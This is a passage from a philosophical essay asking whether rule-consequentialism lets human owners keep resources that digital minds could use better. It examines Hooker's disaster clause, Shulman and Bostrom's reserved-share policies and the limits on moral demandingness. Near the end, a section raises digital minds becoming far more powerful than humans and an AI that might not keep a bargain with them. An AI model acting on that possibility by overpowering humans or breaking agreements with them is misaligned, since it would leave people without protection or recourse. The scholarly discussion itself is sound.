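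Someone who is unsure whether such minds count at all could likewise multiply their welfare by the probability that it counts. A probability above one in six would then favour taking the estate when one claim in ten is genuine. Shulman and Bostrom instead think it more plausible that moral uncertainty should lead people to set something aside for existing humans.

### The freedom not to create

Mulgan's solution is to value everyone's welfare impartially when choosing the code, and to argue that the resulting code would still treat existing people differently. He borrows Hooker's example of a nephew who refuses to have children. Humanity would die out if everybody refused, but if everybody merely felt free to refuse, plenty of people would still have children because they want them. The code therefore doesn't need a duty to have children, and Mulgan thinks people generally live better when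 they can make such choices themselves. Allowing people to create lives of pure suffering would have no comparable benefit, so the code forbids creating them.

Mulgan also compares two rich women, Mary and Martha, who both spend their money on themselves. Mary could have helped existing people in need, and Martha could have created a new happy person, with the same total benefit. Most people would criticise Mary more. Mulgan expects the ideal code to allow such differences because children learn morality from their family and other particular people, and they naturally carry those attitudes over to questions about who will exist. He thinks humans could not internalise a code so impartial that it made no difference who existed.

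An owner who refuses to create digital minds is like Martha. If Mulgan is right, someone who takes the estate for the sake of minds that do not exist has a much weaker excuse than someone who takes it to save existing minds. This is probably the owners' best defence in the creation case, because it does not require a rule-consequentialist to give up any part of her theory of value.

It has two weaknesses. First, the nephew's freedom does little harm because so many other people want children, but nobody knows whether enough people would want to pay for happy digital minds. If hardly anyone did, leaving the choice to owners would mean forgoing the 120,000 good years every year. Second, the freedom not to create anyone is different from a right to stop others from using one's resources to do it. Martha may refuse to have a child, but that alone doesn't show that nobody may take her money to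 support one.

Mulgan also denies that the ideal code would include the simple principle that an act is wrong only if it leaves some particular person worse off. His example is a bomb planted in a forest and set to explode in two centuries. Planting it will change who is born, so its victims would not otherwise have existed. Anyone who had internalised the ideal code would still refuse to plant it. The owners' defender can accept this if she uses the decent minimum as her baseline, since the bomb would kill or maim whoever was there, while the owners kill or maim nobody by keeping an estate.

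The nephew example also contains some evidence against her view. In the passage Mulgan quotes, Hooker says that human extinction through a universal refusal to have children would be "a disastrous consequence". The last generation might have a difficult old age, but most of the loss would be the lives of people who never existed. Hooker was discussing reproduction, not defining the disaster clause, so his remark does not settle what the clause covers. *How Much is Rule-Consequentialism Really Willing to Give Up* (2016) applies Hooker's disaster rule directly to existential risk, and argues that the burden of teaching the rule does not limit its demands there. But many existential catastrophes would also kill enormous numbers of living people, so a clause limited to grave harms would cover those too.

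### What the owners can keep

If digital minds matter as much as humans, none of these arguments lets the owners keep the estate in the rescue case. In the enrichment case, they can keep it if the ideal code gives little weight to extra years in a life that is already long and happy, and forbids adding up small benefits. In the creation case, they can keep it if the code gives uncreated minds little enough weight, for Mulgan's reasons or others. A large enough loss of assurance would also let them keep it in either of these two cases.

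Even this protection might be temporary. Suppose a company borrows enough money to create 120,000 happy minds and run them for a month. When the money runs out, the minds need rescuing, so the creation case has become the rescue case. Shulman and Bostrom note that doubts about creating people no longer matter once the minds exist.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks humans have a reason to oppose creating beings with much greater moral status, power or potential for well-being, because such beings would have the strongest claim to scarce resources and humans might have to give up everything. But this reason may hold only for humans, and a rule-consequentialist counts everyone's welfare. A person-affecting view does not fully support it either. If the humans who would lose out belong to a later generation, and the decision to create digital minds affects which humans are born, those humans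 would not have been better off if the decision had gone the other way.

Agar's worry is also about minds that would need other people's resources, so it does not rule out creating minds that can support themselves. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if humans could have a baby every few minutes, the law might require parents, before creating children, to post a bond large enough to support them. They think similar rules could apply to digital minds. The ideal code could require companies to post such a bond, which would make it harder to turn a creation case into a rescue case. If a company broke the rule, though, its minds would be in as much danger as any others, and the disaster clause would still permit someone to take the estate to save them.

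## The case for reserving a share for humans

Shulman and Bostrom think one division of resources could give both sides of this debate nearly all they want, because humans could live very well on a tiny part of an enormous total. Both sides have so far argued as if either the owners or the digital minds must get everything.

### Three policies

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies. Policy A gives all resources to humans, policy B gives them all to super-beneficiaries, and policy C gives 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. They score C from both a total utilitarian and an ordinary human point of view. The other scores in the table are based on the assumptions that a digital mind needs 1/120 of a human's energy, as in the estate example, and that humans with no resources would die out.

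| Policy | Total utilitarian score | Ordinary human score |
|---|---|---|
| A: everything to humans | under 1% | 100% |
| B: everything to super-beneficiaries | 100% | 0% |
| C: 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | about 99.99% | over 90% |

The utilitarian score for C is based on the assumption that welfare grows in proportion to resources, so giving up 0.01 per cent of the resources loses about 0.01 per cent of the welfare. The human score depends on how rich the future is. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to make the world many orders of magnitude richer, so even 0.01 per cent of its resources would be a fortune.

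They do not derive the 90 per cent figure. Mathers supposes they have diminishing returns in mind, meaning that extra resources help people little once they are very well off. He also notes that Bostrom had doubted this in an earlier paper, because a rich civilisation might invent resource-intensive ways for humans to reach very high levels of well-being.

The estimate is reasonable for a civilisation that settles the accessible universe but much too high for one confined to the Earth. As a rough calculation, suppose that each tenfold increase in humanity's resources, starting from bare subsistence, adds the same amount of welfare. Policy C leaves humans with a ten-thousandth of what policy A gives them, which is four tenfold steps fewer. If total resources were a million times subsistence, or six steps, humans would keep two of the six and C would score only 33 per cent. But the 10²² stars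 within reach give off roughly 10³⁶ times the energy in humanity's food, so humans would keep 32 steps out of 36 and C would score 89 per cent.

### A share is not a title deed

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, repeat the three policies and say more about what humans should receive. The work is a list of short claims that they put forward "very tentatively" and do not officially endorse. They think all of humanity should benefit from a good outcome, and they suggest three minimum levels, each with a weaker case than the one before:

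- Everybody gets at least a fantastically good life.
- Everybody gets at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe.
- Existing humanity controls a significant fraction of all resources and wealth, for example 10 per cent, spread widely among people.

If each person received a quadrillionth of the accessible universe, each would have about ten million stars. Eight billion people would together receive 0.0008 per cent of the total, less than a tenth of what policy C sets aside for humans. Setting aside 10 per cent would give humans a thousand times as much as policy C does, and would lower the total utilitarian score to about 90 per cent.

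None of these levels protects what particular people own now. Suppose humans owned the whole world, which consisted of 10,000 estates like the one in the example and supported ten million people. Policy C would leave them 0.01 per cent, or one estate, which could support a thousand. If the economy then grew to the equivalent of 100 million estates, 0.01 per cent would be 10,000 estates, and humans could keep everything they had started with. A 0.01 per cent share can therefore cover all present human property only if the total is at least 10,000 times what humans now own.

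Even if a share is reserved for humans, it might go to people other than its current owners. Spreading it widely could mean taking land from the largest owners. A code that treated humanity as a whole very generously could still let a society cover those owners' estates with computers while giving every human a fantastically good life elsewhere.

In the *Propositions*, Bostrom and Shulman want strong protection against the expropriation of existing property because a digital society could move so fast. If governments seized property once a century, and history sped up a thousandfold, there would be ten seizures a year and 800 in an 80-year life. They conclude that human security requires extremely stable peace and "socioeconomic protections". But they also think that existing territorial and property arrangements do not offer a stable framework, since nearly all future resources lie in outer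 space, where hardly anyone owns anything yet. These claims are compatible, because people could keep secure title to what they own on Earth without any claim to the rest of the universe.

### The last 0.01 per cent

A reserved share is still subject to the disaster clause. Suppose policy B would produce 10¹² units of welfare, where a unit is one good life-year. If society adopted policy C, later transferring the humans' share to super-beneficiaries would add 10⁸ units. That is only a ten-thousandth of policy B's total, but it is more than 800 times the 120,000 life-years at stake in the estate example. Humans would get only about 830,000 units from the same resources.

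Taking the share would leave humans with nothing to live on, so the threshold should be the very high one for killing rather than the one for theft. But a gain of 10⁸ units might exceed even that threshold. If it did not, the gain in a larger civilisation could. With a total of 10¹⁶ units, the last 0.01 per cent would be worth 10¹² units. If the absolute size of the gain is what matters, the humans' share becomes less secure as the world grows richer, even though it remains the same fraction of the total.

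Bostrom has suggested considering what proportion of the possible good would be lost by reserving a share for humans. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he imagines a machine that could convert the whole accessible universe into whatever produces the most pleasure, killing everyone. He would prefer to set aside the Milky Way for humans and animals, since the other hundred billion galaxies would still provide a "nearly-as-great good (in fractional terms)". He thinks someone could choose this and still give great weight to morality.

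The mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) objects in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* that the other galaxies are the same whichever option Bostrom chooses, so they should not affect how we judge his choice. That choice might be between 10²⁴ beings thriving in the Milky Way and 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. He compares Bostrom's appeal to fractions with excusing a murder by saying that more than seven billion other people are still alive and well. Häggström shares the preference for keeping the Milky Way and admits he might be seduced by the same argument if the decision were his, but he denies that the preference is consistent with taking morality very seriously.

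His objection is even stronger against a rule-consequentialist who defines disasters by the proportion of welfare lost. One death removes a tiny fraction of the world's welfare, so it would not count as a disaster, and nobody would be permitted to break a promise to prevent it. Discovering a flourishing civilisation in another galaxy would make every earthly disaster proportionally smaller. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hooker refers to the "amounts" of expected value at stake, which also favours the absolute measure.

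The proportional measure would not even produce policy C. Any single estate is a negligible part of the accessible universe. If losing a negligible part is never a disaster, nobody may take any estate, and humans keep everything they own. To avoid this, the code would have to add up all the takings and stop them when humans were down to their reserved share. That would be a separate rule about how much humans may keep, which does not follow from the definition of "disaster".

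A better argument for such a rule is that humans who expected to lose everything would have good reason to ban digital minds or fight them, and either could destroy all 10¹² units. A code with a reserve gives up 10⁸ units, so it has greater expected value than a code without one if it reduces the chance of losing everything by more than 0.01 percentage points. This threshold is the same whatever the total is, as long as the reserve is the same proportion of it. A 10 per cent reserve would have to reduce the chance by more than ten percentage points, which is much harder to believe.

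The argument counts only absolute amounts of welfare, so Häggström's objection does not apply. The argument depends on humans having some power to prevent or spoil the outcome and believing that the reserve will last.

### When taking is the only way

The disaster clause's necessity condition could also protect the humans' share. According to Woodard, Hooker allows people to break other rules "when necessary" to prevent a disaster. The definition from Kahn that Woollard quotes likewise covers only cases in which there is "no other way". So someone who can save a life by borrowing a willing neighbour's car may not steal a stranger's.

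In the rescue case, this condition could protect the estate's owners. If society has adopted policy C, super-beneficiaries hold 9,999 times as much as humans do. Even if rescuing a group of endangered digital minds took as many resources as the whole human reserve, the super-beneficiaries could provide them by giving up about a ten-thousandth of what they have. While those resources were available, taking the humans' share would not be the only way to save the minds. The condition would not protect the owners in a poorer world where the estate's power supply was the only one that could be connected in time.

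Another alternative to taking the estate is to buy it. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He could acquire most of them with a small fraction of the world's wealth, because most collectors would rather have his money. Similarly, if a rich supporter of digital minds valued the estate much more than its owners did, she could offer a price they would gladly accept. Some owners would refuse, as some collectors do for sentimental reasons, and she might then be able to get that particular estate only by taking it. But she would rarely need that one if others were for sale.

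The condition gives the humans' share weaker protection when the reason for taking it is to avoid missing a gain, because missed gains do not end as emergencies do. If the super-beneficiaries were already using their 99.99 per cent as well as they could, they could get the last 10⁸ units only by taking the humans' share. Better software might produce an equal gain from their existing resources, but they could use it and take the share as well.

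While most of the universe is empty, though, anyone who wants 120,000 happy minds to exist can make room for them elsewhere. This may take a long time, but on Bostrom's view of the long-term future the delay would matter little. The condition would then protect the estate until other resources began to run out. After that, the owners would need a rule in the code that reserved something for them.

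### Before and after anyone has power

Shulman and Bostrom recommend policy C *ex ante*, before anyone knows how things will turn out, because it hedges against moral error, reflects the variety of moral views, and makes sense as a bargain and as practical politics. Suppose that humans and the supporters of super-beneficiaries each have an even chance of gaining control and imposing their favourite policy. For humans, the gamble between A and B is worth 50 per cent of the best outcome, while C is worth over 90 per cent. For total utilitarians, the gamble is worth about 50 per cent and C is worth 99.99 per cent. Each side should therefore prefer C unless it is almost certain to win.

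A different kind of ignorance would not support policy C. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people should choose rules behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing any particular facts about themselves. If someone choosing had an equal chance of being any being in the world, she would almost certainly be a digital mind, so the humans' share would hardly affect her expected welfare. The case for C therefore depends on two parties each having a chance of winning, and not just on impartiality.

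Once one side has won, it no longer faces a gamble. If the winners are utilitarian super-beneficiaries, they give up 10⁸ units by keeping the bargain, and humans may be too weak to enforce it. Shulman and Bostrom say the greater challenge is to keep either party from trampling on the other afterwards, and they ask whether measures that looked attractive in advance would be morally permissible to carry out later. They think a reserve for humans could be defensible as a practical compromise "whether or not it is optimal at the level of fundamental moral theory".

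To support this, they compare humans with minorities that are expensive to protect: the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. The first two are the most persuasive. Rich countries spend far more than 0.01 per cent of their income on old and disabled people, and few people object that the money would produce more welfare elsewhere. Mathers makes a related point that disability benefits give some citizens more than others because they need more, and hardly anyone considers this unfair. But people support this spending partly because they may be old or disabled themselves one day, whereas a digital mind will never become a human.

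The examples of the rhinos and the Royal Family do not depend on that kind of insurance. They suggest that people will pay a small amount to preserve something they have inherited. But if only the royal budget could save thousands of lives, most people would want to spend it on that. The comparison shows that a modest reserve is acceptable when little else depends on it, but a great deal might depend on the last 0.01 per cent.

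Shulman and Bostrom also propose that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience should have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. This principle would make it hard to justify a reserve for humans that excluded an outdated digital mind needing the same resources. But although 0.01 per cent is a trivial share, giving that much to each of a thousand outdated generations of minds would take up 10 per cent of all resources.

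Rule-consequentialism can explain better than act-consequentialism why the winners should keep the bargain. As with deathbed promises, a code that let them abandon it once they had won would make the promise of a reserve worth little from the start. The winners also could not plead that the missing 10⁸ units were a disaster, because both sides knew about that loss when they made the bargain. If it were a good enough reason to break the agreement, there would have been no point in making one. The disaster clause might still apply to an unforeseen emergency that only the humans' resources could relieve.

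This defence is strongest if the parties have actually made an agreement. A bargain that everyone would have accepted is not a promise, and most of the digital minds who had to honour it would not have existed when the two sides made it. The defence also relies on early benefits, since the reserve prevents conflict while humans are still powerful, but later generations bear most of the burden. A rule-consequentialist who assesses one code for all generations together can count those benefits. If she assessed the code for a generation born long after the danger of conflict had passed, she would find the burden without the benefit. Hooker's phrase "each new generation" leaves unclear which she should do.

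Forethought argues that people who bargained now might get most of what they want from a fairly small share, because the goods they care about most bring quickly diminishing returns. Once they were very rich, they might want only things whose value to them rises in proportion to the quantity, such as galaxies. Then 0.01 per cent of the resources would be about 0.01 per cent as good to them as the whole, rather than over 90 per cent. In a bargain, someone who did not care about digital suffering could also threaten to create a great deal of it unless those who did care gave up part of their share. Forethought thinks superintelligent machines might make contracts unbreakable, which would help enforce a bargain but would not make it fair.

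The most detailed published criticism of the *Propositions* is about whether anyone could make such a deal. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, a LessWrong forum post, calls the list too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as though it adapted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world its concepts would no longer fit. The post suggests that people cooperate largely because their ancestors lived among others of roughly equal power, who could retaliate. Humans have mostly not treated other animals the same way, and if digital minds became much more powerful than humans, humans might be in the animals' position.

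The post accepts the arithmetic of policy C and adds that the arrangement doesn't depend on super-beneficiaries. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would also get 99.99 per cent of what it wanted, and humans would still get more than their entire present world. But nobody knows how to make that deal and be sure that the other side will keep it. A commenter, apparently one of the two authors, replies that the list is the "wreckage of an abandoned book project". The commenter concedes that reasoning by analogy with human society probably works poorly here, but suggests that reasoning from first principles might work no better.

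The paperclip example also counts against treating policy C as a moral discovery. If the same division would satisfy a machine whose goals had no moral value, then the policy appeals in advance because one side is easy to satisfy, which is no evidence of what either side deserves. The worry about enforcement also matters to a rule-consequentialist. She recommends the reserve because it makes humans less likely to resist, but it can do that only if they have good reason to expect powerful digital minds to respect it.

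## Whether an exception that is always in force destroys the rule

A rule against taking property can make an exception for emergencies and still protect car owners, because their cars are rarely needed to save a life. Digital minds could make the exception permanent. If all the land and energy humans own could always do far more good for digital minds, the disaster exception would apply to all human property all the time, and the rule would protect none of it. Rule-consequentialism about property would then collapse into act-consequentialism.

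Limiting the exception to grave harms might not stop it from always being in force. Software can be copied quickly, so the population of digital minds could grow until some of them were always short of power and facing deletion. As soon as one estate had been used to save 120,000 minds, another 120,000 would need the next estate.

### Hunger as a permanent disaster

Hooker had already faced a similar problem with world hunger. In a passage from *Ideal Code, Real World* that Woollard quotes, he says that the starvation of innocent people is a disaster, that people can often save some of them by giving to the best charities, and that the number of lives to save is overwhelming. An unlimited requirement to prevent disaster therefore seems to oblige people to keep giving at least until they are poor themselves.

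Suppose £3,000 saves a life. Someone who earns £40,000 a year can hardly say that a single gift costs her too much. But after she gives, another person is still starving, and the reason to give is as strong as before. Ten gifts would leave her with £10,000. Noggle (2009), in *Give Till It Hurts?*, credits James Fishkin with showing that this is a general dilemma. A principle that requires people to save one life at a small sacrifice becomes overwhelming when it applies to millions of lives in turn, and a principle weak enough to avoid this would hardly ever require anything.

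Letting people give extra weight to their own interests does not solve the problem. Noggle imagines wanting guitar lessons that cost $5,000 and matter to him a quarter as much as his eyesight. The same money could treat 2,500 people for trachoma, which causes blindness if untreated. To be allowed the lessons, he would have to count his own interests 10,000 times as heavily as a stranger's. That weighting would also permit him to refuse to spend a dollar on water to put out a fire about to ruin a stranger's $10,000 car.

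The weights become even more extreme when more is at stake. Southan reports in *Summary*, a short account of Andreas Mogensen's paper "Moral demands and the far future", that people would have to count their own lives a hundred million times as heavily as future lives to put themselves first. Mogensen also argues that such demands can arise when nothing has gone wrong. Even a just and prosperous civilisation could become better and last longer if everyone devoted themselves to improving it. Economic models that give future people full weight imply that every generation should save between 50 and 97.5 per cent of its net income. The creation case has the same structure, because people could still create happy minds even if nobody were suffering.

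Another proposal, from the philosopher Liam Murphy, is that people need only do what would be their fair share if everyone else did theirs. This limits what hunger demands of each affluent person, since a modest gift from all of them might be enough. It would not help the estate's owners, because even if every other owner gave up an estate, theirs could still support 120 times as many digital minds as humans. Their fair share might therefore be the whole estate.

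### A limit counted over a whole life

Hooker's own answer is to limit what people must sacrifice over a lifetime. They should help those in greater need even if their sacrifices add up to something significant, but they need not go further. He counts these sacrifices "aggregatively, not iteratively". If a donor weighed each £3,000 gift iteratively, comparing it only with the life it could save, she would never reach a point where she could stop. Counting aggregatively, she adds up everything she has already given. If £60,000 over a lifetime counts as significant, she has done enough after twenty gifts, though she may give more.

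Hooker leaves "significant" vague because he thinks an exact limit would be too inflexible. He also allows that someone who was very badly off all her life might never have to give anything. He defends the limit by arguing that a rule becomes harder to teach as it demands more for the sake of strangers.

Unlike extra weight for one's own interests, the limit stays the same however many people need help, so someone who has reached it need not give more whether a thousand strangers are still in need or a trillion. This suits it well to a permanent disaster, but it would be hard to accept if one person's sacrifice could save millions. Hooker therefore makes an exception when extreme self-sacrifice is the only way to achieve "some good on the order of the saving of a significant proportion of humanity".

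The estate on its own is far too small for this exception. Saving a tenth of humanity, or 800 million people with forty years left each, would add up to 32 billion life-years. The estate could provide 120,000 a year, so it would need about 267,000 years to do as much good. But about 267,000 such estates could do it in one year, so it matters whether the code considers owners one at a time or all together. Hooker's wording suggests one at a time, since he describes a sacrifice that is the only way to achieve the good. Considering everyone together could also undo his answer to world hunger, because rich people's combined gifts could save an enormous number of lives.

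### When human survival is at stake

In *How Much is Rule-Consequentialism Really Willing to Give Up*, Kaczmarek argues that the cost of teaching people to prevent disasters does not limit what they must do to reduce existential risk. He supposes there could be at least 10¹⁶ future human lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point would then add an expected 100 billion lives. Even if ten billion people had to give up everything good in their lives to achieve this, the gain would be ten times the loss.

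Kaczmarek argues that such a rule would not be too complicated to teach. Individuals need only internalise a general rule to minimise existential risk, because institutions can work out which policies reduce it most.

His calculation is most persuasive if only one generation has to make sacrifices. But the ideal code is meant for each new generation. If all 10¹⁶ people had to make sacrifices for the same small reduction in risk, the rule would be worth having only if each of them gave up less than a hundred-thousandth of a life, or about seven hours. A rule that required more would be justified only if each generation's efforts reduced the risk further.

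Kaczmarek does not think this makes the theory unacceptably demanding, because ending lasting harms such as hunger would also improve humanity's chances of survival. For example, instead of sending inspectors to Iran's nuclear facilities to reduce the risk of nuclear war directly, people could send food and clothing to the poorest Iranians, which might also make the region more stable. Humanity could therefore expect life to get better under the rule. The philosopher Hilary Greaves raised the worry that faster development might bring dangerous technology sooner. Kaczmarek answers that the danger depends on how people handle the transition, and that a world without hunger would handle it better, though he admits that the distant effects of any policy are very hard to know.

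The estate's owners cannot expect a similar benefit. Feeding the hungry and protecting humanity's future both help human beings, but giving the estate to digital minds makes its human owners poorer. Nor can they rely only on the burden of teaching people to give up the estate. The estate would produce 119,000 more life-years a year for digital minds than for the thousand humans it could support. To cancel that gain, the teaching would have to take 119 years of good life from each of those humans every year.

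### The child in the pond

Noggle objects to Hooker's limit with the example of Alice, who has already made every sacrifice her theory requires. She then finds a child drowning in a shallow pond, and rescuing the child would only muddy her clothes. If there is a limit and she has reached it, she may walk past. Hooker admits that his limit can seem "counterintuitively mean", but he does not see how morality could avoid demanding too much without one. Noggle thinks this is a serious problem for someone who defends his theory by its fit with our moral convictions.

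Noggle suggests treating the duty to help others as an imperfect duty, one that requires people to adopt a goal but leaves them some freedom in how and when they pursue it. On this view, other people's welfare must be one of the central projects of a person's life. He compares this to having two lifelong dreams, restoring a 1967 Mustang and touring Europe. Someone with both dreams need not spend equally on them, but if she kept booking better hotels and never spent anything on the car, we would doubt that she cared about it. Similarly, affluent people should spend less on their other projects to leave something for strangers. For the moderately affluent, he suggests something like a tithe. Alice's duty is never finished, so she has to save the child, but she does not have to give away everything she owns.

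Woollard agrees about Alice and adds an example from the philosopher Peter Unger. Bob, who is about to retire, has put nearly all his savings into a vintage Bugatti that he cannot insure. A runaway trolley will kill a child unless he diverts it onto a side track, where it will destroy the car. Most people think he must divert it, but few think he must give his life savings to famine relief.

Woollard concludes that there are two duties, one to contribute regularly to ongoing needs such as famine relief, and another to make substantial sacrifices when one is personally involved in a crisis. People are more likely to be personally involved if they are nearby, have met the victim, or are the only ones who can help. Woollard thinks these features matter only because people naturally respond to them and the code needs some way to pick out a limited number of cases that call for large sacrifices.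 Such cases should be rare, and someone who faced one after another could eventually say that she had sacrificed enough.

Woollard wants to limit these cases because she thinks a person's body and other resources should be mostly for her own use. This reason is more useful to owners than Hooker's argument about the difficulty of teaching rules, because it is directly about who controls what they have.

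Digital minds would make it harder to tell a personal crisis from ongoing need. If 120,000 of them are about to lose power in a distant data centre, their situation resembles a famine. But a company could send each owner a message from a different endangered mind, saying that only her money could save it. She would then have met the victim and might be the only person able to help. The company could produce such crises as fast as it could copy minds, so the code would probably have to treat them as ongoing need, however personal each one seemed.

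### Whether teaching costs set the right limit

Tim Mulgan, who asks which code it would be best to teach, also relies on the burden of teaching a code to limit what morality demands. In *Rule Consequentialism and Demandingness*, Sauchelli (2025) doubts that either his limit or Hooker's works as intended.

One of his objections is that people can learn surprisingly demanding moralities. Novice Buddhists learn that there is no enduring self, a belief that may make them more impartial. Other societies have taught people to accept human sacrifice or carry out suicide attacks, and this may not have taken much effort beyond starting early. These examples don't show that a demanding code would make people's lives go well. But Hooker's argument would support a much higher limit if children could learn to give away much more than he expects.

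Sauchelli also thinks the burden of teaching a more demanding code is often the wrong explanation for the limit on what a code demands. Suppose I may spend fifteen minutes counting blades of grass on my lawn when I could be helping my local community. It seems odd to say this is permissible because teaching me otherwise would be too burdensome. He considers basing the limit on human nature instead, meaning the evolved traits that most humans share, such as an instinct for self-preservation. But some people are naturally violent, and a code should not become more lenient because they find it hard to change. A rule-consequentialist would still have to decide which natural traits count. For example, an owner's attachment to a very large estate might deserve less allowance than a parent's attachment to a child.

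Mulgan asks whether people today could justify their way of life to those living in "broken futures", where basic resources are scarce. Sauchelli suggests that such futures might be permanent emergencies. He thinks they may justify a more demanding morality, because a theory that requires little of the present generation could place large burdens on later ones. This argument applies more clearly to the rescue case than to the creation case, where the owners' refusal would burden nobody.

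### Giving and being taken from

Even if Hooker's limit is right, it applies only to what people must give up themselves. Suppose an owner has reached the limit by giving a third of her wealth to digital minds, and an official then orders the rest transferred to them. The official sacrifices nothing, so the limit does not forbid the order. The order is justified if it prevents a disaster large enough to override the property rule.

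One of Woollard's examples shows how this could happen. John can save a Londoner from a year of torture only by lying to Harriet and undergoing three months of torture himself. The Londoner's suffering is bad enough to permit the lie but may not be bad enough to require John's sacrifice. Similarly, the needs of digital minds might permit the official to take the owner's estate without requiring her to give it up.

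World hunger raises the same problem. If saving several lives can justify theft, someone who had given all that Hooker requires could steal from the rich every day and send the money to charity. Unger accepts something close to this, since he argues that people may generally impose large losses of property on others to prevent suffering and death. Hooker can object to such thefts by appealing to his argument from assurance, but not to his limit on sacrifice.

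The owner can reply that a limit on how much she must give is worthless if other people may seize what it lets her keep. The strength of this reply depends on the reason for the limit. If the reason is that people's resources should be mostly for their own use, as Woollard thinks, then seizing what she keeps defeats the limit's purpose. But seizure need not defeat that purpose if the limit exists because people find it hard to learn to give. Many people who would never donate 30 per cent of their income pay that much in tax. A permission to take from the rich might even be easy to teach, because most people would have nothing to lose.

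But everyone, including the rich, is meant to internalise the ideal code. The rich would have to believe that the official was right to take their property, feel guilty about hiding any of it, and teach their children to feel the same. This might be almost as hard as learning to give it away. If only a few people owned large estates, though, only a few would find it hard, and society could choose them for the same reason it might choose a small group of organ donors in Lawlor's example.

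### From an exception to a new property rule

A better argument for limiting seizures is that they can reduce the wealth available in later years. Suppose seizing all of a country's spare wealth could save 2,000 lives in the first year. If owners then worked and saved less, so that the spare wealth halved every year, further seizures would save 1,000 lives, then 500, and so on, for a total of just under 4,000. A tax of only a tenth might not discourage owners much and could save 200 lives every year. After twenty years the tax would have saved more lives than the seizures ever could, so a code meant for every new generation should include the tax rather than the seizures.

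The tax also shows how the code could deal with a permanent disaster without a permanent exception. If people may always take everything above a certain amount, nobody really owns more than that amount. It would be simpler to teach children that this much belongs to each person and the rest goes to those who need it. The rule against taking others' property would then cover less but remain firm. Owners would lose part of their wealth but could feel secure about the rest, because neither a neighbour nor an official could take more by citing a never-ending need.

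The disaster clause can therefore stay narrow if it covers only sudden emergencies, such as a failing data centre that can get power in time only from the estate, and if taxes or a reserved human share deal with permanent needs and opportunities. If the clause depended only on the size of the gain, it would always apply, because a large enough gain would be available from every estate every day.

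This would protect the owners from sudden seizure but not necessarily from a very high tax. Taxes to relieve hunger have to leave people with a reason to work and save. An estate's land and power supply depend much less on its owners' work, and digital minds might be able to manage both. If so, taking most of the estate's resources every year might barely reduce what it could produce later, and the best tax might leave the owners with very little. A high tax would be harder to justify if it discouraged digital minds from investing in their own property.

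## Whether digital minds would have to learn the same rules

The arguments about the burden of teaching a code all concern human pupils, who find complicated or very impartial rules hard to learn. Digital minds might learn much more easily. Engineers could teach one digital mind a complicated and very impartial code, then copy that mind a million times, and every copy would know the code and want to follow it. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a digital mind that begins life with extensive moral knowledge and never lacks the motivation to do what is right.

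Hooker's comparison of codes A and B shows how much this could matter. Code B brought 5 more units of benefit than code A, but teaching it used up 7 units instead of 1, so A was better by one unit. Suppose that copying either code into a digital mind uses up nothing, and that the figures are averages over everyone who learns. If a sixth of the learners are digital, the average used up in teaching falls to about 0.8 units for A and 5.8 for B, and the codes tie. If more than a sixth are digital, the complicated and demanding code B is better, even though human children find it as hard to learn as before.

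### Hooker's parenthesis

Hooker has anticipated something like this. The formula in his 2000 book does not exclude any new generation, but a 2005 version, which Woollard quotes, adds a parenthesis excluding everyone born after a breakthrough that "significantly reduces the costs of internalising more complex or demanding codes". A footnote in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* makes the same exclusion. Hooker explains elsewhere that he means generations whose natures differ from ours because of genetic engineering or some other technological breakthrough.

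The 2008 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry likewise refers to acceptance by "new generations of humans". But Hooker uses the phrase to explain why a society's existing racism should not affect the choice of code, so it is weak evidence that he meant to exclude machines.

The parenthesis may not apply to digital minds, because their arrival would not make learning any easier for human children and so may not be a development of the relevant kind. If it does count, the parenthesis excludes every later generation, including human ones, and does not specify which rules they should follow. They might have to keep the code that suited earlier humans, or they might need a new one. If they need a new one, the parenthesis does not help an owner who lives alongside digital minds, because she belongs to an excluded generation.

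If the earlier code still applies, her protection rests partly on a stipulation. Woollard includes the parenthesis in the definition of a disaster that she thinks Hooker should accept. On that definition, the difficulty humans have in learning rules would partly determine how much digital welfare must be at stake before someone may take an estate. A digital mind could fairly object that the theory claims to justify rules impartially but ignores how easily most of the population could learn better ones.

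Hooker could reply that he chooses his formula for its fit with our moral convictions. Critics cited in the encyclopedia entry complain that rule-consequentialism makes familiar rules depend on facts such as human nature, and always using human learners as the standard would reduce that dependence. But people formed their convictions about theft when every owner and every thief was human, so those convictions may be a poor guide to this case.

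The stipulation would also protect owners less than it seems to, because it determines only who learns the code. The welfare of digital minds still counts, and the burden of teaching humans to give up the estate was already far too small to offset a gain of 120,000 life-years.

### What remains if digital learners count

In his paper on non-identity, Mulgan describes the features of rule-consequentialism as departures from an act-consequentialist ideal, each a response to human limits and fallibility. If he is right, the ideal code for less fallible minds should stay closer to act-consequentialism. It could contain many more exceptions, since such minds would remember them all and rarely misapply them.

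In the first example, where one claim in ten was genuine, the stakes ceiling was 2,000 units. If digital minds checked claims so well that every one they acted on was genuine, the formula would give a ceiling of 200, made up of 100 units for the owners' loss and 100 for lost assurance. Without the lost assurance, the ceiling would be 100, and the code would permit any theft that did more good than harm, as act-consequentialism does.

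Accurate calculation would reassure owners who feared losing their property by mistake, but they would have as much reason as ever to fear losing it when the calculation was right, since a super-beneficiary could nearly always make better use of it. Assurance would therefore still count in favour of the property rule, but it would have to matter much more to justify the rule. When one claim in ten was genuine, forbidding people to take the estate was worthwhile if each taking would have deprived everybody in a country of 100 million people of about an hour of good life. If every claim is genuine, each taking would have to deprive each of them of more than ten hours.

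### Whose acceptance counts

A rule-consequentialist could also give up the assumption that everyone needs the same code. Leonard Kahn argued for this in 2012. He distinguishes an absolute version of the theory, with a single ideal code for everyone, from a relative version, with different codes for different groups or individuals. He thinks the relative version fits better with our convictions about benefits that leave nobody worse off. His examples involve populations that have no contact with each other. If a special code would benefit one population and could not affect the other, it seems pointless to insist on the same code for both.

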